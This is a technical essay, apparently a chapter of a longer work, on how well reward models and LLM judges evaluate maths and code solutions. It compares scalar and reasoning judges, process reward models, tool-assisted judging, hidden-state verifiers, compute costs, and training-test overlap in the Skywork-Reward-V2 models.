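The 2024 Skywork model would still choose the wrong maths solution about a third of the time even if it didn't prefer elaborate answers. It may make some of those mistakes because it can't do the maths. How much this matters depends on whether a judge has to be able to solve a problem to mark somebody else's answer.

### When checking is easier than solving

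Factoring 8,051 by hand is tedious because all the small primes fail, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give factorisation as an example of a task where checking is trivial compared with solving. Similarly, a program may take hours to write but only seconds to check if it comes with a good set of tests. A reward model usually can't run anything, though, so it has to work out from the text what the program would do.

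A written solution can also make checking easier by supplying the idea. In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) gave GPT-4 the problem of finding $1/a + 1/b$ when $a + b = 7$ and $a^3 + b^3 = 42$. GPT-4 failed when given only the problem, but it correctly accepted a solution that uses the formula for a sum of cubes to get $ab = 43/3$, then divides $a + b$ by $ab$ to get 21/43. The hard part is thinking of the formula, and a judge only has to confirm that the solution applies it properly.

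Other solutions offer no such shortcut. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, discuss a problem in which the point (4, 7) is on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$. One point must therefore be on the graph of $y = f(x)$, and the task is to add up its coordinates. A wrong solution goes like this:

1. Substituting the point into the equation gives $f(2 \cdot 4) = (7 - 1)/3 = 2$.
2. Dividing the x-coordinate by 2 gives the point (2, 2) on the graph of $f$.
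3. The sum of the coordinates is 4.

All the arithmetic is correct, and dividing by 2 sounds right because replacing $x$ with $2x$ squeezes a graph to half its width. A judge can't test the answer directly, since the problem doesn't say what $f$ is. To find the mistake, the judge has to redo step 2, and doing that solves the problem. Step 1 established that $f(8) = 2$, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The solution should have doubled the 4, because it was going from the squeezed graph back to the original one.

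Longer solutions are even harder to check. One bad step can ruin a solution, so a judge must check every step before accepting it. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will reject about a third of correct 20-step solutions. A more lenient judge would reject fewer of them but would probably miss more real errors.

### A judge that solves and compares

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no way to check an answer except by solving the problem itself. The judge accepts the answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge solves the problem, and $k$ the number of possible answers. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, it accepts a correct answer with probability $c$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. Then

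$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions has an AUC of 0.73. For questions with almost unlimited possible answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the formula becomes $(1+c)/2$, which gives 0.80 for the same judge. A judge that solves only $1/k$ of the problems, the chance level, has an AUC of 0.5, so its marks carry no information about which answers are correct.

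These figures are too optimistic if the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes. In the example of the discounted coat, a judge that also calculates the tax on the original price will get $68, so it will accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one. If $\rho$ is the probability that the judge's own answer matches a given wrong answer, the AUC is $(1 + c - \rho)/2$. For a judge that solves 60% of problems and always shares the policy's mistake on the rest, the AUC is 0.60 instead of 0.80.

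Chen and colleagues compared the formula with real judges. On research-level maths questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 27%, where guessing would get 20%, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions it solved 57% and had an AUC of 0.74, slightly below the formula's limit of 0.78. One of the five comparisons exceeded the limit, with Claude Haiku reaching an AUC of 0.79 on graduate-level science questions, where the limit was 0.69. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Haiku may solve more problems when it can read somebody's attempt. The AUC may also be inflated because it pools answers to different questions. A judge that gives high marks to every answer on easy questions will seem to recognise correct answers, because most of those answers are correct.

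The tests were small, with 210 answers in maths. The model also leaves out cases where a judge can do a quick check, such as looking at the units or trying an extreme value, so it is best read as describing judges who have no such check.

### JudgeBench's premise

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on a related idea, that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This fails for factorisation, where a model could be bad at guessing factors and still reject every wrong guess by multiplying. The idea is more plausible for JudgeBench's competition maths.

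Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves, to see whether judging is easier than solving. For three of the models, overall accuracy at judging was within about 2 points of accuracy at solving. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 7 points more accurate at judging. They conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated.

But the two percentages don't measure the same thing. A solver has one attempt to produce the answer itself, while a judge only chooses between two answers but must pick the right one in both orders. Chen and colleagues' model suggests a fairer comparison. A judge could try to solve the problem, pick the answer that matches its own, and flip a coin if neither does. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems, it is right in a single showing with probability $q = (1+s)/2$. Its JudgeBench score should then be between $q^2$, if its successes in the two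 showings are independent, and $q$, if they always coincide.

| Model | Maths: solves | Maths: expected as judge | Maths: actual as judge | Code: solves | Code: expected as judge | Code: actual as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 63–79% | 75% | 74% | 76–87% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 65–80% | 66% | 88% | 88–94% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 70–84% | 70% | 67% | 69–83% | 50% |
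| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 47–69% | 64% | 64% | 67–82% | 26% |

(The paper's table seems to swap Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning. The 68% here is 38 out of 56, which is the number of maths questions.)

All four models judge maths better than they solve it, and Tan and colleagues infer that logical errors in maths are generally easier to identify. But a judge that solved what it could and guessed the rest would have the same advantage, because some of its guesses would be right. The maths results are therefore weak evidence that checking is easier than solving.

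In coding, all four models judge much worse than this method predicts. Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. One likely reason is that correct programs may look completely different from each other, while correct solutions to a maths problem usually end in the same number. So a judge that has written a working program still has to trace the other two to find out which one fails. With only 42 coding pairs, each score is uncertain, but the gap is large for every model.

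A result from the same benchmark suggests that some reward models can judge answers without solving the problem. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, got 77% of the maths pairs right. If it worked by solving each problem and comparing the answers with its own, it would have to solve about 54% of the problems, nearly as many as GPT-4o. That seems unlikely for a model with 8 billion parameters that writes no reasoning, so it was probably responding to something else in the answers.

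Wrong answers sometimes contain surface errors, such as contradictory statements. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for these errors in solutions from 15 models. They found fewer in solutions from stronger models, and judges had more trouble rejecting those models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. A judge that can't do the maths may therefore be useful for a weak policy but become much less useful as the policy improves.

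### Whether better solvers are better judges

*Confidence as a Reward* compares eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of 0.83 with their accuracy on RewardMATH.

Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.97 if they were a random sample, but they aren't, because models from one family share much of their training. The correlation is good evidence that solving and judging tend to improve together in these two families. It can't show that mathematical ability makes a model a better judge, because the larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. It is also a poor guide to the ranking of two similar models. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 40.2% on RewardMATH, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter version's 38.5%.

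Part of the link between solving and judging also comes from how the study measures judging. The reward is the average probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a solution's final answer after reading the reasoning, rather than a verdict the model gives. This is close to measuring whether the model would have written that answer itself.

Two training experiments in the same paper show that a model's accuracy as a judge can change without a similar change in its ability to solve problems. The first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own solutions, chosen so that the correct one had much higher confidence than the wrong one. After two rounds, its RewardMATH accuracy rose from 27.1% to 38.7%, while its score on 500 MATH problems barely changed, from 71.2% to 71.4%. The second used the first round's data to train the same base model as an ordinary reward model, which classifies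 solutions as correct or incorrect. This model scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so a reward model can evidently fail to use the mathematical ability of the model it came from.

Even so, the choice of base model matters. Malik and colleagues report that, in maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct outperform even those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. These are some of the maths scores that they list for RewardBench 2, by base model and preference data:

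| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 64.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT (built on Llama) | 65.6% | not listed | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | not listed | not listed | 69.9% |

The Qwen model leads the best 70B model by three questions out of 183 with both datasets, but trails it by two with the Tulu data alone. Each score also comes from the best of several training runs, which adds some luck. So the results don't establish that the Qwen model is better, but keeping up with models ten times its size is still impressive.

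Much of Qwen's advantage over Llama models of similar size seems to exist before the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Using both datasets, a reward model built on the raw Qwen 7B scored 68.3%, while one built on the raw Llama 8B scored 61.2%. The natural explanation is that some of Qwen's mathematical ability carries over, but the two families also differ in many other ways.

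Zhou and colleagues' study is larger and separates problems by difficulty. Fifteen models, ranging from one with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, attempted 2,347 maths problems and then judged one another's solutions. Each judge saw one solution at a time and accepted or rejected it. A judge's score was the average of the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

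On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved in 40 to 50% of attempts, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. On hard problems, which they solved in 10 to 30% of attempts, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and better solvers were only slightly better judges. A single correlation over all the problems hides this difference. Replacing a judge with a model that is somewhat better at mathematics may therefore help least on the hardest problems.

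Part of the explanation is that judges often write their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. On harder problems, they rejected more correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. In 39% of the judgements that rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the judge made a mistake in its own attempt to solve it. This fits Chen and colleagues' account of a judge that solves and compares, but it doesn't explain most of the false rejections.

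### Strong solvers that judge badly

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could solve the problem about the graph of $f$ but not judge solutions to it. On its own, it correctly worked out that $f(8) = 2$ and that the answer was 10. As a judge, it marked the point (2, 2) as accurate and (8, 2) as not following from the steps, and it chose the wrong solution.

Sun and colleagues tested models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The models misjudged between 15% and 35% of the pairs whose questions they had solved. On MATH problems it had solved, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged 34% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

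Some of this gap may arise because models don't solve problems reliably. A model that solves a problem once might fail on the next attempt, and on a multiple-choice question it might have guessed. Guessing may be why Qwen's figure was higher, 45%, on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions with four options. So the results don't entirely contradict JudgeBench's premise, which concerns models that solve problems consistently.

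When Sun and colleagues included the correct answer in the prompt, all the models judged with around 95% accuracy. Not knowing the answer was therefore a large part of the difficulty. But a judge that knows the answer can compare it with the last line of each solution, so high accuracy in this setting doesn't show that the judge can follow the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also tried to close the gap by training. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own solution before judging, and rewarded it for a correct solution, a correct verdict, or both. These are the shares of solved problems that it misjudged, averaged over MATH and two other tests:

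| Training | Solved but misjudged |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.3% |
| Reward for solving only | 44.5% |
| Reward for judging only | 30.4% |
| Reward for both | 21.1% |

Rewarding solutions alone made the judge worse, so getting the answer isn't enough if the model doesn't learn to use it in the verdict.

Zhang, Fu and Jin studied the same relationship for a harder task, in which the judge must find the first wrong step in a solution. On MATH problems, GPT-4 found that step, or correctly said that there was no error, for 61.5% of the problems it had solved and 23.0% of those it hadn't. This large difference may not mean that solving helps with judging. Most of the correct assessments were of solutions with no errors. Such solutions are probably more common on easy problems, which GPT-4 is also more likely to solve, so it could judge better on the problems it had solved even if solving them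 didn't help.

The scoring also has problems. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, an implausibly low figure for that model, which suggests that their marking rejected many correct answers. In another case, GPT-4 spotted that a solution had the signs of sine and cosine the wrong way round, but got no credit because it gave the step number as 3 instead of 2. The study's examples are therefore more informative than its averages.

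*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were usually better at checking their own solutions to olympiad problems than at writing them. For each problem, the paper compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged correctly. But this comparison favours checking. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a judge that accepts all ten will be right about six, matching the solver's score without checking anything.

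Many weaker judges came close to doing this. Pandit and colleagues' published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones. For GPT-5, the figures were about 94% and 79%. Judges that were better at solving very hard problems generally ranked higher, and the researchers suggest that a judge may need some minimum solving ability to catch errors at all.

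## Scoring in one pass and reasoning before the verdict

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4.1 at catching errors in olympiad solutions. The two models differ in many ways, one of which is that GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. A scalar reward model scores a solution in one pass, without reasoning first, and this is a third cause of its mistakes in judging maths, alongside a preference for style and an inability to solve the problem.

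### What fits into one pass

A scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B sends every token through the same 32 layers before it computes the reward, so no chain of calculations can be longer than 32 layers. Longer responses get more computation because they have more tokens, but a difficult proof gets no more computation than an easy essay of the same length.

A single pass is enough to catch some errors. If a solution says that 25% of $80 is $25, everything needed to spot the mistake is in one line, and the model can check many such lines in parallel. The limit matters when the check takes several steps. In the problem about the graph of $f$, the judge has to start from $f(8) = 2$, work out that the point is (8, 2), and notice that the solution gives (2, 2). A one-pass model has to do all this within its layers, without writing down any intermediate results.

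A generative reward model writes its judgement one token at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_a$ and $y_b$, the probability of a judgement $j$ with $T$ tokens is

$$P(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_1, \dots, j_{t-1})$$

When a reward model writes its reasoning first, its verdict depends on all of that reasoning. To write 1,000 tokens, the model runs through its layers 1,000 times, each time with its earlier results available. It can also write more about a proof than about a greeting. But an early mistake can carry through to the verdict.

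### From the question to the verdict

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of generative reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompt tells the model to work in stages. On the problem of the discounted coat, a judgement that followed it would go like this:

1. The judge decides whether the task is reasoning or chat. A price calculation is reasoning.
2. It solves the problem: 80 × 0.75 = 60, and 60 × 1.1 = 66.
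3. It compares both answers with its own solution, quoting or summarising them. Answer A takes 10% of $80 instead of $60, while answer B's result matches.
4. It names B as the better answer.

For chat questions, which here include safety questions, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria instead of a solution. It explains the weights and evaluates both answers against the list.

On maths, RM-R1 solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its own solution, like the judge modelled in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, and it is just as vulnerable to mistakes it shares with the policy.

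The training has two stages. In the first, *distillation*, the model learns to imitate judgements by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgements for just under 9,000 comparisons. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat prompts. The researchers gave those judgements to OpenAI's o3 along with the right verdicts, and o3 wrote corrected versions. Because o3 was given the verdict, some of its reasoning may justify the choice without showing how to reach it.

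The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons. The model writes seven judgements of each pair, and each earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 for the right verdict or −1 for the wrong one. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}$$

If five of the seven verdicts are right, each right one gets $A \approx 0.63$ and each wrong one gets $A \approx -1.58$. The update makes the five correct judgements more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts are the same, the pair provides no training signal.

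The reward depends only on the verdict, so bad reasoning that happens to pick the right answer still earns the full reward. In one of the paper's examples, the trained judge compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It picks the answer labelled as better, partly because the other list includes vision loss, which it treats as untypical, although retinal damage is a well-known complication of the disease.

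Flaws in the training data can also let a reward model rank answers without checking the maths. Chen, Li and colleagues dropped about 30% of a popular preference dataset because every rejected answer from one source contained a stray formatting token that the chosen answers lacked. Most of the dropped pairs were about maths and code, and a reward model could have learned to rank them perfectly by detecting the token.

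*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains judges with reinforcement learning. It turns prompts, including those with no checkable answer, into comparisons whose correct verdict is known. The judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and re-check whether the answers they were judging were correct.

RM-R1's results on RM-Bench are much better in maths than those of earlier reward models:

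| Model | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 65.6% | 56.8% | 66.3% | 94.8% |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.2% | 66.8% | 75.3% | 93.9% |
| RM-R1, from a 32B reasoning model | 91.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% | 95.4% |

The reasoning model in the last row is a version of Qwen trained on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that much of a judge's skill at maths comes from general training in reasoning, before any training as a judge.

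The table overstates the benefit of writing out the reasoning, because the models it compares also differ in base model and training data. Chen, Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same data to give its verdict immediately. That version scored 75.4% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. Reasoning and the reinforcement learning used to teach it therefore added 3.7 points, though the gain in maths may have been larger.

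### One judge at three levels of effort

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, has a setting for how much effort it spends on reasoning before it answers. Tan and colleagues used it as a judge on JudgeBench at all three levels, with the same prompt each time. Because only the effort changes, the results show fairly directly what longer reasoning adds:

| JudgeBench subject | Pairs | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra pairs right, low to high |
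| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 7 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 20 |
| Maths | 56 | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 2 |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 7 |

(*Skywork-Reward-V2* reprints the low-effort maths score as 83.4%, but 47 pairs out of 56 is 83.9%.)

The gains in reasoning and coding are almost certainly real. In coding, o3-mini missed seven pairs at low effort and none at high effort. If effort made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. In reasoning, it missed 30 pairs at low effort and 10 at high effort. Even if it missed no pair at both levels, chance would produce such a split only about 0.2% of the time.

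The maths result is inconclusive. A gain of two pairs could easily be luck, but if the correlation between the results at low and high effort is 0.5, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true gain could also be as large as 12 or 13 points. The gain in reasoning is probably larger than the gain in maths. The difference between them is 17 points, which equals its margin of error if results at the two effort levels are uncorrelated and exceeds it if the correlation is 0.5.

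Maths had less room to improve, since o3-mini missed only nine pairs at low effort. Some of those pairs may be mislabelled. If Land and Bikel's estimates hold for this set, a perfect judge would disagree with about five of the 56 labels, and o3-mini at high effort disagreed with seven. But coding started from nearly the same score and still reached 100%, so the high starting score can't fully explain the small gain in maths.

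The type of question probably matters too. JudgeBench's reasoning questions include puzzles in which the solver has to deduce from a list of clues who lives in which house. Solving one takes many dependent steps, and overlooking a single clue can change the answer. Tracing a program is similar. Most of the maths questions may need less reasoning than o3-mini does at low effort. On knowledge questions, reasoning can't supply a fact that the judge never learned.

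A result in *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives another reason to doubt that the maths pairs test reasoning. The paper's scalar model with only 0.6 billion parameters got 82.1% of them right, one pair fewer than o3-mini at low effort. Like the older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, it was probably using other clues in the answers or had learned from overlapping data. It scored only 66.3% on the reasoning pairs and 59.5% on the coding pairs.

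Even at low effort, o3-mini wrote its own answer before judging, because the prompt asked for one. Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with and without this instruction. Its maths score rose from 66.1% when it named the better answer directly to 75.0% when it first wrote its own answer and analysed both solutions, a gain of five pairs. Its coding score fell by one pair.

### Switching the reasoning off

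A larger test comes from Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used small Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first, and showed them each RewardBench pair in both orders. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters:

| RewardBench section | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Computation, relative to no reasoning |
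| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5× |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9× |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5× |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5× |

The model used the most extra computation on maths and code. A scalar model can't adjust its computation in this way. The paper reports the largest gains in the Chat Hard section, but its results show larger gains in the Reasoning section at all three model sizes.

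Reasoning also made the judge more consistent. On a sample of maths and code pairs, it picked the same answer in both orders 76% of the time without reasoning and 96% with it. If the accuracy figures average over both orders, then about half of the errors without reasoning came from verdicts that changed with the order. The rest came from pairs where the judge picked the wrong answer in both orders, and reasoning reduced these from about 11% of pairs to 2%.

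In many of RewardBench's maths pairs, a reward model can identify the correct answer from style alone, so the 96% itself means little. The comparison is still useful because the pairs were the same with and without reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to help the judge without letting it reason. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised its score on maths and code by only 2 points and used nearly nine times the computation. Combining three votes added less than 1 point. Providing a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1.5 times the judge's own computation and added almost 9 points, less than half the gain from reasoning.

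### Scoring each step

For answer A to the coat problem, a process reward model should give high scores to the steps that reach $60 and a low score to the step that calculates the tax. The user can then see where the mistake is, and the model doesn't have to compress its assessment of a whole solution into one hidden state.

To rank solutions, the developer has to combine the scores for each solution's steps into one. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, the developer can multiply them, but this penalises longer solutions. When every step gets 0.97, a solution with 5 steps scores 0.86 and one with 20 steps scores 0.54. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but then a single misjudged step can give a correct solution a low score.

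According to Chen, Li and colleagues, many process reward models depend heavily on human labels for individual steps and work only in a particular domain. Most also judge each step without writing out any reasoning, so they struggle with steps that take several calculations to check. They also have to improve on taking the most common answer among many attempts by enough to justify the extra computation.

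### Running the code

A judge with a code interpreter can run a program instead of working out from the text what it does. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a judge. A language model decides which tools suit each answer, runs them, and bases its verdict on the results. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge gives the verdict.

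Each of 310 competition-level programming problems paired a reference solution with a GPT-4 program that failed the tests. Ordinary judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. Tools raised the accuracy of the judge based on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31% to 71%, and that of a judge that writes its own solution first from 38% to 72%. Scores so far below 50% suggest that the ordinary judges preferred GPT-4's style. Part of the improvement may therefore come from overcoming that preference, since the result of running a program doesn't depend on its style.

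Tools helped less in maths. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools scored around 56%, and an ordinary judge that wrote its own answer first did better. Some of these problems may have wrong answer keys, because a strong model rarely fails easy problems and a wrong key would make its correct answer count as a failure. On RewardMATH, however, the judge with tools beat the same ordinary judge.

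Running a program shows whether the code works, but a calculator checks only the arithmetic. It would confirm that 10% of $80 is $8 without catching the mistake in answer A. To catch that, the judge has to translate the problem into code correctly, which requires nearly solving it. Tools can also lower accuracy, as they did by up to 9 points on RewardBench's simple coding pairs, where judges based on GPT-4 models already scored above 97%.

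### Reading the solver's hidden states

Scalar reward models and LLM judges both have to read a solution from the beginning, although the policy has already processed every token of it. Earlier research found that a language model's hidden states often contain signs of whether its answer is correct. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) uses these signs by feeding the policy's hidden states at the end of each reasoning step to a small network that ranks the solutions. The network is trained on the policy's own solutions and whether each reached the right answer, so nobody has to label individual steps.

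The network has about 2 million parameters. Li and Zhu compared it with a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the text, using several policies and four maths benchmarks. HSRM did as well or better in 15 of 16 combinations. Both verifiers are far smaller than RM-R1, so the result is evidence that hidden states provide useful information with little compute, but it doesn't show that they can replace a judge that reasons.

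The method also needs access to the policy's hidden states, so it can't grade a person's solution or one from a model available only through a company's website. It may miss mistakes the policy makes confidently. If a policy has learned to calculate sales tax on the original price, its hidden states may contain no sign of the error.

### The cost of reasoning

RM-R1 can write up to 8,192 tokens per judgement, while a scalar model writes none. Chen, Li and colleagues found that RM-R1's accuracy rose as they increased the limit from 512. Writing these tokens takes longer than the number of calculations suggests, because a model can read a solution's tokens in parallel but has to write its own one after another.

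Comparing answers in pairs takes much more computation than scoring each one separately. To pick the best of 16 answers, a scalar model needs 16 passes. A pairwise judge that compares every answer with every other, in both orders, writes 240 judgements. A knockout tournament reduces this to 15 comparisons, or 30 judgements with both orders, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

During reinforcement learning, the policy can write its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the current one. If these steps take times $T_1$ and $T_2$, each round takes $\max(T_1, T_2)$ instead of $T_1 + T_2$. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that the two times are often similar on complex tasks, so the reward model's reasoning may add little delay, though the developer still has to pay for the extra computation.

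Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements improves accuracy only slightly. On the correctness part of PPE, the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 72.9% with a single judgement and 73.7% with a majority vote of 32. The 8-billion-parameter version gained more, rising from 59.2% to 61.9%, but remained far behind the larger one.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, save computation by reasoning only when the model seems uncertain. The model first gives $M$ quick answers in parallel, and the method measures how far they agree:

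$$\text{Consensus}(x) = \frac{\text{number of votes for the most common answer}}{M}$$

If the consensus is at least 0.8, the model keeps the most common answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark items needed only quick answers. If the quick answers together take a tenth as much compute as the long reasoning, the average compute falls to $0.1 + 0.42 = 0.52$ of what the model would use if it always reasoned. On RM-Bench maths, the three models that Xue and colleagues built on Qwen came within 0.2 points of the RM-R1 models of the same size.

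Agreement among quick verdicts doesn't guarantee that they are right, though. If a judge chose between two answers at random, at least four of five verdicts would agree 37.5% of the time. A judge with a strong preference for elaborate answers may give the same wrong verdict every time, and the method would then skip the reasoning that might have corrected it.

### Where reasoning did not help

Reasoning did little to improve Safety scores in the Qwen3 tests. The model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 71.6% without reasoning and 71.7% with it, but 84.5% when given written criteria for a good refusal. The larger model scored 95.3% with criteria and 87.7% with reasoning. A judge can't deduce a convention about when to refuse, so it is better to state it in the prompt. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on both Safety and Chat Hard even with reasoning, so a judge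 apparently needs some minimum ability before reasoning helps with such items.

Starting from a reasoning model can also make a reward model worse at judging safety. Of the two RM-R1 models with 7 billion parameters, the one built on a reasoning model scored 17 points higher on RM-Bench maths but 7 points lower on safety.

Reasoning before the verdict also does not guarantee that a judge will beat a good scalar model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports JudgeBench scores of 42.0% and 60.0% for the J1 models, and 73.4% for its own scalar model built on Qwen3-8B. JudgeBench shows each pair in both orders, which is harder on judges than on scalar models, but that may not explain the whole gap.

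Early RewardBench 2 results put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53.4% in maths, far below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.1%, although both models reason before answering. But in the results Malik and colleagues published in 2026, Pro scores 89.8% and Flash 85.2%. Pro's rise amounts to about 67 of the 183 questions, far more than chance could explain. The early score therefore probably reflects how the test was run or a problem with an early version of the model, and is poor evidence that reasoning made Pro a worse judge.

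A switch from rating the answers to choosing the best one doesn't seem to explain the difference. Choosing the best of the four answers gives a whole number of successes, but 53.4% of the 183 questions is 97.7, 81.1% is 148.4, and Pro's later score corresponds to 164.3. All three scores therefore seem to include partial credit for tied ratings. A length limit could have cut off Pro's reasoning before it gave a rating, or the scoring program could have failed to read some of its ratings, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

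## Overlap between training data and public test items

In July 2025, an experimental scalar reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family, with 8 billion parameters, matched o3-mini, a judge that reasons at length, on JudgeBench. The scalar model used a single pass over each answer and averaged 83.4% across the four subjects. Pooling all 350 pairs, as Tan and colleagues do, gives 81.7%, or 286 correct pairs, three more than o3-mini at its highest effort. The comparison favours the scalar model, because o3-mini had to be right with the answers in both orders. Either a single pass can do much more than the results of earlier scalar models suggested, or part of the model's score comes from familiarity with the test.

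*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes training on a benchmark's own items from tuning a model towards the benchmark without them, for example by training on similar questions or the same answer format. If a model can write out test items that weren't in its prompt, it almost certainly trained on them. A drop in score when the items are changed slightly is weaker evidence, because tuning alone could also cause it.

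Overlap can also be accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items can enter training data, including copies of benchmark files on the web, blog posts that work through the problems, and training sets that contain similar questions. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), relatively small amounts of test material can inflate scores, even when rephrased.

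### How Skywork built the models

The developers collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the comparisons contain text written by language models, and roughly 7.5% of the prompts are about maths.

In the first stage, people checked a small "gold" set of comparisons, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set with similar gold examples in their prompts. The developers trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and used its mistakes to decide what to label next. If the model gave the correct label of a gold pair a probability $p$, they fetched $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked data:

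$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight similar pairs were therefore added for each pair the model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with a probability of 0.9. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

The second stage needed no human labelling. The developers trained another reward model only on comparisons that people had verified. One of their filters kept a comparison if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of LLM judges. They selected 26 million comparisons in total. The selection seems to have mattered, because in an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unselected comparisons didn't improve on the starting model.

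The experimental "40M" version was also trained on some of the 14 million discarded comparisons, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the swaps. But the developers say they lacked the resources to examine this pool rigorously, so they know less about it than about the rest of the training data.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 maths |
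| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 73.4% | 77.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 80.0% | 77.6% |
| The same, 40M version | 96.0% | 83.4% | 83.1% |

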